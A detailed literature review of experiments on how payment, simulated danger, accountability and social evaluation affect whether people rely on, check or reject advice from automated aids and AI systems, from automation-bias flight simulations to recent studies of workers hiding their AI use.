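According to Sieck and Arkes, the 1986 paper explained the harm feedback does on such tasks by suggesting that it might lead people to abandon a good rule. A formula that is right 70% of the time fails on about six students in 20, and people can take each failure as a reason to try something else. This may explain part of the old result, but it cannot explain the new one, because pay had its largest effect on the first apartment, before participants could have learned anything from their results.

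The experiments also differed in whether people knew the aid's error rate. Participants in the honours experiment knew that the formula would be wrong three times in ten, which may have encouraged them to try to beat it. The description of the Vienna algorithm that drew on experts covered its data and inputs but gave no error rate. No experiment described here randomly varied whether paid participants were told the error rate, so this explanation remains untested.

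The hope of beating the aid explains these results less well. People pricing apartments had better grounds for thinking they could add something than people predicting honours, who saw the same grades that the formula used. The apartment group could see photographs and written descriptions that the algorithm ignored, yet paid participants still relied on it more. Even among those the researchers classed as overconfident, individual pay raised the weight given to the algorithm's advice by 0.08, compared with 0.15 among the rest, and that difference could be due to chance. Participants who considered themselves familiar with the task responded to pay at least as strongly as the others, which is hard to reconcile with the account of the baseball experts.

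The aid's accuracy may matter as well as people's hopes. Carree, Hunton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision aid reliance*, gave 403 students an aid that was right between 50% and 90% of the time and put them under one to four pressures to perform. When the aid was right up to 80% of the time, reliance peaked and then fell as pressures were added. They suggest that pressure arouses people and that too much arousal interferes with sensible use of the aid, but this explanation did not fit the results at 90%. The honours formula was right 70% of the time, which is in the range where more pressure can reduce reliance. But the experiment varied the number of pressures, so it does not isolate the effect of money, and with about 20 students in each combination of accuracy and pressure, it could locate the peaks only roughly.

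The form of the answer also differed. Participants predicting honours had to accept or reject the formula's answer, while those estimating a price could move part of the way towards the advice. An estimate can also be nearly right, whereas a predicted category is either right or wrong. In *Learning from Feedback* (1991), Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues studied how the strictness of scoring affects people who predict an outcome from two clues without any aid. Payment improved performance when the scoring was lenient and worsened it when the scoring was strict. Camerer and Hogarth attributed the harm to experimentation, because paid people under strict scoring kept changing their approach.

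A simpler possibility is that pay makes people less likely to take the easiest option. In the honours experiment, the easiest option was to follow the formula, and unpaid participants already did so nearly all the time, which left little room for their reliance to rise. In Vienna, participants had already entered their own estimate, so the easiest option was to leave it unchanged. This would explain the direction of both results, and it agrees with the effort-cost model if the model counts the effort of changing an answer as well as the effort of working it out.

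The timings from Vienna fit this account only partly. Among people with an algorithm, performance pay added about six or seven seconds per apartment, nearly all of it spent on the first estimate rather than the revision. The extra time did not make the first estimate more accurate among people who later saw the plain AI advice. Perhaps thinking harder about the price made them realise how little they knew, but the experiment did not measure their confidence at that stage.

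We can't separate most of these explanations by comparing the studies, because the studies differed in the task, the aid, the form of the answer and when the advice appeared. The participants also differed, since those in the later experiment had grown up with algorithms that price flights and recommend films. An experiment could separate the main explanations by randomly assigning whether people are paid for accuracy, whether they see the advice before or after making their own estimate, and whether they can give an answer between the two.

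### Using the aid or relying on oneself

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have also attached money to people's choice between their own answer and an aid's. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, ran three experiments with nearly 275 students on a visual detection task and found that the students were biased towards relying on themselves. The students rated automated aids more favourably than human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated ones. The researchers' explanation is that people expect automation to be perfect and so judge its mistakes harshly.

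In one of Dzindolet's studies, people looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 images and saw an automated aid's answer after giving their own. They received 50 cents for each correct answer on ten randomly selected images, up to $5. More than 80% preferred their own answers to the aid's. The study can't show whether payment affected this preference, because everyone was paid on the same terms and an unpaid group might have been just as self-reliant. *The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information*, by Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn, nevertheless comes close to concluding from it that people avoid automation when money depends on it.

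McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, randomly assigned participants to conditions that differed in stress and in whether money was at stake. Participants learned a pattern with help from two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable, which alternated every ten rounds. Money had a stronger effect than stress on decisions about whether to rely on the reliable partner, but neither had much effect on decisions about the unreliable one. People also took longer to reject the reliable partner's advice than to accept it, and longest when they were under stress and had money at stake.

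Verame and colleagues also varied payment, in a laboratory study at the University of Southampton, but tied it to which task participants chose. The 60 participants, nearly all students, had half an hour to complete up to 30 tasks. They could correct the grammar of a short English paragraph or work on a handwritten document in Filipino, a language they did not know. Each Filipino document came with a typed version that appeared to be the work of a program but was typed by a researcher, who planted the errors. Participants could check the typing, accept it without looking, or leave the document.

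Twenty people were paid a flat £6 regardless of performance. Another 20 earned 50p for each correct document and 20p for each correct paragraph, and the remaining 20 had these rates reversed. On average, documents made up 25% of completed tasks for people on flat pay, 69% when documents paid more, and 16% when paragraphs paid more. How people were paid had a large effect on how much they used the program's output.

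Participants checked about four in five of the documents they completed, so they usually did not rely on the program's output even when they used it. The proportion of tasks on which people accepted the program's typing unchecked did not differ significantly between the pay schemes, although with 20 people in each, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Showing people the program's confidence rating for each document did increase unchecked acceptance. More than half of the documents accepted unchecked had the highest rating.

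## Do higher stakes change stated trust or the detection of wrong advice?

How often people follow advice does not show whether they notice when it is wrong. Someone with more to lose might check an aid's answers more carefully and catch more of its mistakes while her opinion of it stays the same. Or she might say she trusts it less but keep accepting its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to measure stated trust and error detection separately, and few experiments on stakes have reported both.

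If people use "trust" to mean how dependable they think an aid is, higher stakes alone should not change it, because they learn nothing about the aid from a larger bonus. Higher stakes could still affect trust indirectly. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) argues that people with more at stake examine an AI's advice more critically, and that finding errors may then lower their trust.

### Ten cents and stated trust

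*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested the effect of a small bonus on trust. The study recruited 1,994 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read information about 40 real speed dates and predicted for each whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a machine learning model's answer and could change their own.

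All participants received $1.50, and a randomly chosen group also earned ten cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4. The researchers separately varied whether they told people that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or told them nothing about it. All participants saw the same predictions from the model, and halfway through they learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

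The researchers had preregistered two hypotheses, that the bonus would affect trust before this feedback and that it would do so afterwards. Their formal measures of trust were behavioural: how often participants' final predictions matched the model's, and how often those who initially disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Participants also rated their trust in the model from 1 to 10 for each half of the experiment. The bonus had no significant effect on any of these measures. The differences in stated trust were so small that chance alone would produce larger ones about nine times in ten.

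With roughly 1,000 people on each pay scheme, this null result rules out an effect on stated trust larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the standard deviation were two points, that would be about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The ratings could also reflect changes in trust, since what people had heard about the model's accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in their ratings for the first half, though less than 1% for the second.

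Participants rated their trust for the first half at the end, when they already knew the model's score, so they may have misremembered their earlier trust. The ratings for the second half do not have this problem, and they show no effect of the bonus either.

The behavioural results provide little evidence about error detection. Both measures counted agreement with the model whether it was right or wrong, so if the bonus had led people to accept more good predictions and fewer bad ones, the two changes could have cancelled out. Participants also could not check the model's predictions about strangers on a date, so thinking longer could not prove a prediction wrong.

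### Rewards for catching a wrong answer

In a maze, people can find out whether an AI's advice is right by putting in more effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 114 people to find the true exit from large mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one exit for each maze. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, and looking for that mistake is much easier than solving the maze.

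Each participant earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Overreliance, measured as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted, was lower for 50 cents. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). These figures appear to be in log-odds, the usual scale for modelling yes-or-no outcomes. If so, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions for one cent would accept about 28% of them for 50 cents.

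The drawn route had a larger effect, estimated at 2.47, which on the same scale would reduce a rate of 50% to about 8%. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated the two effects in separate statistical models, and neither model tested whether the reward worked differently for people who could see the route. The reward might have had less effect on them, since they could check easily and may have done so even for one cent. It might also have had more, because their extra effort was more likely to succeed.

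The evidence on rewards comes from few decisions per person. By my count, each person saw 16 test mazes and got four wrong suggestions, about two at each reward level. The researchers also did not report how the reward affected acceptance of correct suggestions, so some of the improvement could come from a general reluctance to agree with the AI. However, anyone who solves a maze can tell whether the AI's suggestion is right.

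The experiment cannot show whether the reward changed stated trust, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after working for both rewards. The researchers also tried to keep trust steady by giving no accuracy figure for the AI and no feedback once practice ended.

Similarly, Marcoccia and colleagues found in two of their studies that having money at stake increased correct answers among people with access to AI advice but made no meaningful difference to people without it. In one of these studies, the stakes also reduced requests for advice, so some of the gain may have come from avoiding misleading advice rather than recognising it.

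### A bonus for checking an AI's figures

Many people who use AI at work have to check its output for mistakes. To reproduce this task, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed each of 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants either accepted it or flagged it as wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

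Participants received £1.95, and a randomly chosen half could win another £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Independently of the bonus, the experiment varied whether participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, and whether they saw three wrong or three right figures at the start. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

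The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, on the number of figures people flagged, or on either type of mistake (accepting a wrong figure or flagging a right one). People who could win it flagged slightly more figures, including right ones. The accuracy of the first three figures made no clear difference either. Having to type a correction, a small amount of extra work, affected checking more than the bonus did. It led people to flag fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms.

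Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too small or may have seemed out of reach. It was worth an average of 7.5p per eligible participant, or less than a penny for each table, which took most of a minute to check. They also suggest that people were already doing their best at a difficult task. Participants caught 82% of errors that involved a mistyped or invented number and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A larger prize might make people read more carefully, but they would still need to understand the rules to catch that last kind of error.

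People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than the bonus did. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in general. Those with less favourable views accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate. This held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, though they measured them for fewer than half of the participants.

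Making people more sceptical might not improve their checking. The researchers randomly assigned the bonus but not participants' attitudes, so sceptics may also have differed in knowledge or carefulness. Sceptics also flagged more of the correct figures, which suggests that they were partly just more willing to object.

Four in seven of the figures were wrong, which gave people who objected often an advantage in accuracy. Suppose a sceptic flags ten percentage points more of the wrong figures than an enthusiast does, and also ten points more of the right ones. Her accuracy would be 1.4 points higher than the enthusiast's. If the AI were right nine times in ten, her accuracy would be eight points lower.

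The survey also measured participants' general attitude to AI, which is different from trust in the system that supplied these figures. Participants answered the attitude questions before they heard about the bonus, so their answers cannot show whether the bonus changed their trust.

### Risks other than money

Human-factors researchers have also raised the stakes by simulating danger. Hoesterey and Onnasch built a virtual-reality testbed in which people repair equipment on a fictional planet. To reach the equipment, they walk along a ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. They must first work out whether the atmosphere threatens the ramp and, if it does, protect the ramp with the right alloy. If they choose wrongly, the ramp starts to crack, and anyone who doesn't get back in time falls for a second and a half before the picture fades.

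In one experiment with this testbed, 65 participants worked at both heights with an automated aid. The aid gave 34 of them a complete diagnosis of the atmosphere, which they could accept or verify by reading instruments. For the other 31, it only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to read some instruments.

People who received a complete diagnosis checked more of the relevant instruments at 70 metres than at half a metre. They also took longer over each repair, at 42.6 seconds compared with 38.7. They therefore relied less on the aid when the danger seemed greater, but their trust ratings showed no detectable difference between the two heights. With only 65 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest change in trust, but the researchers had predicted no change because the aid was equally reliable at both heights.

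The aid in this experiment never made a mistake, so the extra checking could not catch an error or lower trust by exposing one. The researchers excluded the three people who relied on the aid most, who had never verified a diagnosis. The sense of danger faded with repetition, especially at 70 metres, so the effect might shrink over a longer period.

Sato and colleagues (2020) tested a milder threat by telling some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed badly. The threat had no overall effect on trust in the automation, though participants under a heavy workload reported slightly more trust when they faced it.

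Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, used a similar threat to study whether trust guides behaviour. They told some participants that poor performance would make the session longer without extra pay. Participants worked with a warning system that varied in how reliable it was and in whether it tended to give false alarms or miss real problems. The researchers estimated that stated trust accounted for part of the effect of these errors on responses to alarms among participants who faced the threat, but not among the others.

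Chancey and colleagues proposed that trust plays this role only when people have a clear choice and something to lose. Someone who doubts an alarm may respond to it anyway if a needless response has no consequences for her. If a mistake could keep her in the laboratory longer, she has a reason to act on her doubts. Higher stakes could therefore make stated trust a better predictor of behaviour without changing trust itself.

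Experiments without a deliberate threat fit this account. Wiczorek and Manzey varied an alarm's reliability and found that people responded according to how reliable they thought it was, but the researchers could not establish any role for trust. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, likewise questioned training and design advice that assumes trust drives people's responses whatever kind of error an alarm makes. But such analyses depend partly on correlations between trust and behaviour. Researchers can randomly assign the alarm's reliability and the threat, but not trust, so another difference between people may affect both their trust ratings and their responses.

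Fictional dangers have had mixed effects on behaviour. Perkins and colleagues (2010) added driving hazards to the story behind a route-planning task, and participants relied less on the automated planner. In a military navigation task by Lyons and Stokes (2012), a human and an automated tool offered advice, and participants relied more on the tool when the risk of attack was high. But the human adviser gave no reasons, and at high risk always recommended a route that conflicted with the record of past attacks, so participants had grounds to reject that advice whatever they thought of automation.

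Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) point out in *In Automation We Trust?* that Lyons and Stokes had only 40 participants and did not measure trust. In a later experiment, 126 people chose the safest route for a military convoy after receiving conflicting advice from a human and an automated tool. Trust in the human rose as perceived risk increased. Behaviour therefore shifted towards the tool in the first experiment, while stated trust shifted towards the human in the second, but this contrast may reflect differences in the advice.

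### What can a null result over a range of cents show?

The speed-dating experiment is good evidence that a bonus of ten cents per correct prediction makes little difference to stated trust in a model whose advice people cannot check. It is weaker evidence about stakes in general, partly because the bonus gave people little reason to use the model well. Participants could earn up to $4 on top of a flat payment of $1.50, but they would have earned most of that bonus without the model. Someone who gets 65% of predictions right alone would earn an average bonus of $2.60, compared with about $3.20 if she adopted all of the model's predictions. She would therefore gain 60 cents over the whole experiment, or a cent and a half per prediction, by trusting the model completely.

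A reward may also affect checking only above a certain size. In the maze experiment, about one suggestion in four was wrong. If a check always reveals the right exit, checking is worth about a quarter of the reward on average: 0.25 cents for a one-cent reward, 2.5 cents for a ten-cent reward, and 12.5 cents for a 50-cent reward. Someone who minds the effort of checking as much as losing five cents would check only for the 50-cent reward. A researcher who compared only the one-cent and ten-cent rewards would find no effect and might conclude that money doesn't influence whether that person checks.

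Both experiments offered a bonus of up to about $4, but Yin and colleagues divided it among 40 predictions, while Vasconcelos and colleagues divided it among about eight mazes. The larger bonus per maze may help explain why only the maze experiment found an effect on behaviour, though the tasks also differed in whether effort could expose a wrong answer.

Higher stakes also had little chance to lower trust by exposing errors in these experiments. The speed-dating participants received the same feedback about the model whether or not they could earn a bonus, and the aid in the virtual-reality experiment made no errors. Someone who has reason to check an AI system's output over months of use could discover many of its mistakes and might trust it less as a result.

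Yin and colleagues warn that a null result over a few cents cannot show that a doctor making a life-or-death decision would respond to advice in the same way. Higher stakes also do not necessarily lead to better checking. A doctor has much more to lose than someone solving mazes, but she may also have less time to check the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to work through an AI's explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence of clinical testing instead.

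Choosing a more serious subject for an experiment does little to raise the stakes for participants. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) points out that a loan default, for example, hardly affects the people who predict it in an experiment.

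## What happens when users are evaluated or held accountable?

Experimenters who cannot put much money at risk can still hold participants accountable by telling them they will have to explain their decisions. This is also closer to ordinary work, where a pilot answers to an airline and a recruiter to a manager. Researchers have mostly studied accountability as a remedy for automation bias, which is relying on an automated aid instead of checking. The bias produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid missed it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong instruction even though better information is available. More recent experiments test what happens when evaluators judge people for using AI at all.

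### The errors that an aid introduces

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka measured how many such errors an aid causes. In one study, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

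| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not possible |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed far more of the six unannounced events and followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, yet they still did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop helping them once it failed on about one event in five. (Skitka puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59%, and only that figure agrees with the group's total score.)

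A high opinion of the aid does not explain these errors, because the students underestimated its reliability. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. Nearly a quarter of them still followed all six wrong instructions. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. A correlation among 39 people cannot show that off-loading caused the errors, but it is a reason to test whether making users responsible again reduces them.

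Three of Skitka's other studies suggest how this might work. People read scenarios describing what a computer and some gauges indicated and how reliable each was. Given information from both sources, they showed little general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and disbelieved them. Evaluation might therefore reduce errors simply by giving people a reason to check the gauges.

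### Having to justify one's performance

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested how accountability affected students' errors in a flight simulation. Four groups expected to justify, respectively, their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their response times, and how well they tracked the target. A fifth group did not expect to justify anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not accountable. Accountability for response times or tracking did not have this benefit.

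The difference makes sense if people work hardest at whatever they expect the evaluator to ask about. Checking a gauge before responding improves accuracy but takes time, so a student who expects questions about speed has good reason to follow the aid's instruction at once. Tracking the target also draws attention away from the gauges. Similarly, an employer who holds staff accountable for how many cases they each close in a day could leave automation bias unchanged or even make it worse.

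Telling people to check seems to be a weaker remedy. In another of the NASA studies, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an imperfect aid. One group was told that they could verify its instructions, and another that they must. A third group was told to verify and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Of six wrong instructions, students told that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 and those told only that they must followed 3.31, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those taught about the errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. None of the training reduced omission errors.

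Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error, even though the researchers had told both members of each crew that they were responsible for monitoring. One possible reason is that crew members could rely on each other, whereas a person who expects an interview has to answer for their own performance. The co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which probably made it harder for them to watch the gauges.

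### Pilots who felt accountable

Accountability imposed by experimenters did not have the same effect on professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

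The link between feeling accountable and double-checking is weak evidence that accountability works only if people feel it. The researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so it may have been more common among careful or experienced pilots, who would have double-checked anyway. Checking could also have led pilots to report the feeling, since a pilot who has just checked every instrument has good grounds for saying that she felt responsible. The researchers also found this link in an analysis they ran after the main comparison had shown no effect, and a search through several possible explanations is more likely to turn up a chance result than a single planned test.

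The pilots' own accounts of what they did are another weak point. Pilots often remembered seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there, so they may also have misremembered their state of mind. Such errors make a link between felt accountability and checking harder to interpret, though they would not necessarily create one.

The imposed accountability may also have failed because airline pilots are used to regular assessment, so an experimenter's request for a justification added little to what they already expected of themselves. Students earning course credit have much more room to become conscientious.

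Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* that people in two populations were less prone to automation bias if they saw themselves as accountable. The same group carried out the student and pilot experiments, and this conference paper probably describes early results from them, so it should not count as a third piece of evidence.

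### Later tests of accountability

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied both accountability and the aid's reliability. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with the help of an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but accountability eliminated this difference. This is encouraging, because careful users should be able to protect themselves from a bad aid.

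The experiment was small, though, with only 13 students for each combination of accountability and reliability if the researchers divided them evenly. A comparison of two groups that size will usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, so the two groups of accountable students may still have differed. The number of identification errors also does not show whether accountable students avoided them by catching the aid's mistakes or by no longer using it and searching for themselves.

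*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) examined this question in AI used for hiring. The 93 participants, nearly all students, imagined that they were recruiters and chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers had planted three errors per job: the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening each applicant's page.

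One group received basic instructions. Another also received a warning that similar systems make errors. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
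| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning led people to open more of these pages for the first job and look further into the applicants' answers to a chatbot for the second. Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on checking, though they reported feeling more responsible (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 among those with basic instructions). Neither message significantly improved their choices, but participants already picked more than four of the five right applicants, so there was little room for improvement.

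Kupfer and colleagues suggest that students in a laboratory expect to be evaluated regardless of their instructions, so the group with basic instructions may have felt accountable as well. They also suggest that responsibility improves performance when people must answer for how they reached a decision but not when they must answer for how it turned out. This second suggestion is less convincing because they had told the responsible group to expect questions about the reasoning behind their choices.

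The experiment could also have missed a real effect. The researchers planned for effects of 0.4 standard deviations, but with about 30 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. For the first job, the data are consistent with responsible participants opening anywhere from about four fewer to about eight more detailed pages than the basic group. The warning worked better than nothing, but the legal reminder showed no clear benefit. Even so, the result gives little support to organisations that hope to secure human oversight by reminding staff of their legal duties.

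### Accountability in a shared task

In the experiments described so far, the aid gave information or advice and the person decided what to do with it. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) instead studied people who had an AI agent as a partner. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes the same experiment in more detail.

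Forty students played a 16-minute game in which they and the agent each ran a hospital. They scored a point for every patient treated and could give the agent a doctor, nurse or surgeon. The agent shared its own staff about as generously as the player did. Half the students read that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview afterwards. The other half heard that a hard-drive fault had stopped the computer from recording data, and the researcher left an unplugged drive next to the computer to make this believable.

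Students who expected an interview gave the agent an average of 13.9 staff members, compared with 9.25 among the others. The agent's hospital treated more patients as a result (58.0 against 53.2), but the students' own hospitals treated slightly fewer (79.6 against 82.6). Together, the two hospitals treated 137.6 patients with accountability and 135.8 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, as the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about two patients to a gain of about five. León and colleagues also report that accountable students took longer to decide.

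Wilkins interprets the sharing as greater engagement with the system as a whole. Players might equally have shared to look good, because one who kept all her doctors would have more to explain than one who gave some away. The combined score does not settle which explanation is right. Sharing is also a different behaviour from relying on advice, so we cannot conclude from this result whether accountable people trust an AI more. Accountable players changed their strategy in a way that lowered their own score without clearly benefiting the pair.

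Students in the comparison group believed that nobody was recording the game. This may have made them less serious than ordinary participants, who know that a researcher will look at their results. Telling participants in an ordinary experiment to expect an interview might therefore change their behaviour less than it did in this one.

### When does accountability improve thinking?

Psychologists had found similarly mixed results long before AI advisers existed. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse. They concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly specific conditions. People should learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they should not know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares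 about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how people reached the decision.

It matters when people learn that they must explain a decision, because someone who has already made up her mind will look for ways to defend it. If a recruiter accepts an AI's ranking and then hears that she must explain her choice, she may search the applications for evidence in the ranking's favour. If she hears beforehand, she still has a chance to notice that the second-placed applicant lacks a required qualification.

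The audience's views matter because it is easier to win approval by agreeing with them than by working out the right answer. Wilkins describes a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their views to someone with a different position either shifted their views or thought about them in a more complex way. Accountability may therefore lead an employee to follow bad AI advice because their manager is enthusiastic about AI, or to reject good advice because their manager dislikes it, without needing to check the advice in either case.

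Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. Participants in laboratory experiments often don't know their audience's opinions, but employees usually know what their managers and clients want to hear.

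Accountability can also misdirect effort, as pay may have done among people who had a good formula to follow. Ashton also required some of the people rating bonds to justify their ratings, and treated this as a form of pressure much like the prize. In Skitka's simulator, however, people could put the extra effort into reading gauges that were always correct. Accountability seems most likely to help when people have something reliable to check the aid against.

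*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of how organisations evaluate employees, covers the benefits and limitations of judging people on how they decide. One benefit is fairness, since a careful decision can turn out badly through no fault of the person who made it. But a manager who reviews the process needs some idea of what a good one looks like. If the manager's standard is a record that the employee looked at the AI's output, the employee can meet it by ticking a box, and "the system recommended it" may become an acceptable justification for a mistake.

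### When using AI counts against the user

Many evaluators judge the person who made a decision as well as the decision itself, and using AI can affect their opinion of that person. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found across four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people in total that people who use AI at work expect others to think less of their competence and motivation, and that this expectation is correct.

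*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), a poster by the same researchers, describes some of the individual steps. In one study, employees expected to seem less competent, less diligent and lazier if they got help from AI than if they got the same kind of help from another source. In another, people judged employees who used AI more harshly on all three qualities than employees who had other help or none. The comparison with other help suggests that observers object to more than the fact that an employee had help. In a hiring task where participants' choices affected their pay, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did.

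Reif began this research after hearing employees at several organisations express doubts about using AI. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that they hesitated because of the social consequences rather than problems with its output. Such an employee could give an AI system top marks on a trust questionnaire and still avoid using it. The students interviewed by Pal and colleagues had a similar worry but used AI heavily because nobody could see them doing so. Image concern can therefore raise or lower reliance, depending on whether other people are watching.

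*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers evaluated identical computer code and were told different things only about how the engineer had produced it. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Lower-quality work cannot explain the penalty, because the code was the same. The reviewers may still have been reasoning sensibly, because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if a machine wrote part of it.

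The penalty also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which people criticised the use of AI for social tasks much more than for practical ones such as writing code or organising schedules. This is compatible with the lower ratings for engineers, because people may see nothing wrong with using AI to write code and still conclude that the person who used it is less skilled.

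How the AI is used can even reverse the effect. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients and watch a technician carry out an ultrasound scan for blood clots. The technician worked without AI, asked an AI for help, or worked with an AI that monitored the scan automatically and stepped in when necessary. People rated the technician's expertise highest with automatic monitoring. They gave lower ratings to technicians who made errors, even when the scan eventually succeeded.

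Perhaps people see asking for help as a sign of doubt but automatic monitoring as a routine precaution. If so, an employer could reduce the penalty by giving everyone the same AI check, so that nobody has to be seen requesting it. But these participants were imagining themselves as patients judging a technician, and a manager deciding whose contract to renew might see the matter differently.

### Rejecting good advice to look capable

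A penalty for using AI affects reliance most if people change their behaviour to avoid it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether they do in a field experiment with 450 remote workers in the United States, hired through an online labour market. The workers sorted images into categories with the help of AI recommendations, and could win a contract extension based on feedback from a human resources evaluator. For some workers, the evaluator could see how much they had relied on the AI.

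Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible adopted fewer of its recommendations, and their performance fell measurably, so on balance they would have done better to take the advice they rejected. They rejected it even though they knew that Almog had told the evaluator to assess how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI help. An evaluator following that instruction would have had no reason to penalise someone for taking good advice.

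Almog also reassured the evaluator that the workers had a strong record on the platform. If workers had worried only about seeming incompetent in general, this should have eased much of their worry, but they still relied less on the AI when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Almog used the platform's public feedback feature to give workers a real incentive to reveal their concerns. They feared that heavy reliance would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement, and they considered that confidence essential for working with AI.

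The effort-cost model can include this fear as a penalty for accepting advice. For example, the woman who labels photographs for 6p each accepts advice in private if it is at least 47% likely to be right. If accepting advice in front of an evaluator feels to her like losing 2p, that cancels out the effort she saves, and she accepts only advice that is at least as likely to be right as her own judgement. If it feels like losing 3p, the advice must be at least 97% likely to be right.

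A little embarrassment could therefore correct overreliance, while slightly more would cause underreliance. This may partly explain why the older accountability experiments and Almog's support different conclusions. Students in the flight simulator were following wrong instructions that they could have checked, so they had a lot to gain from accepting them less readily. Almog's workers had good advice and no perfectly accurate gauges to check it against. Another difference is that the students had to justify their performance, whereas the workers' reliance on the AI was itself visible to others.

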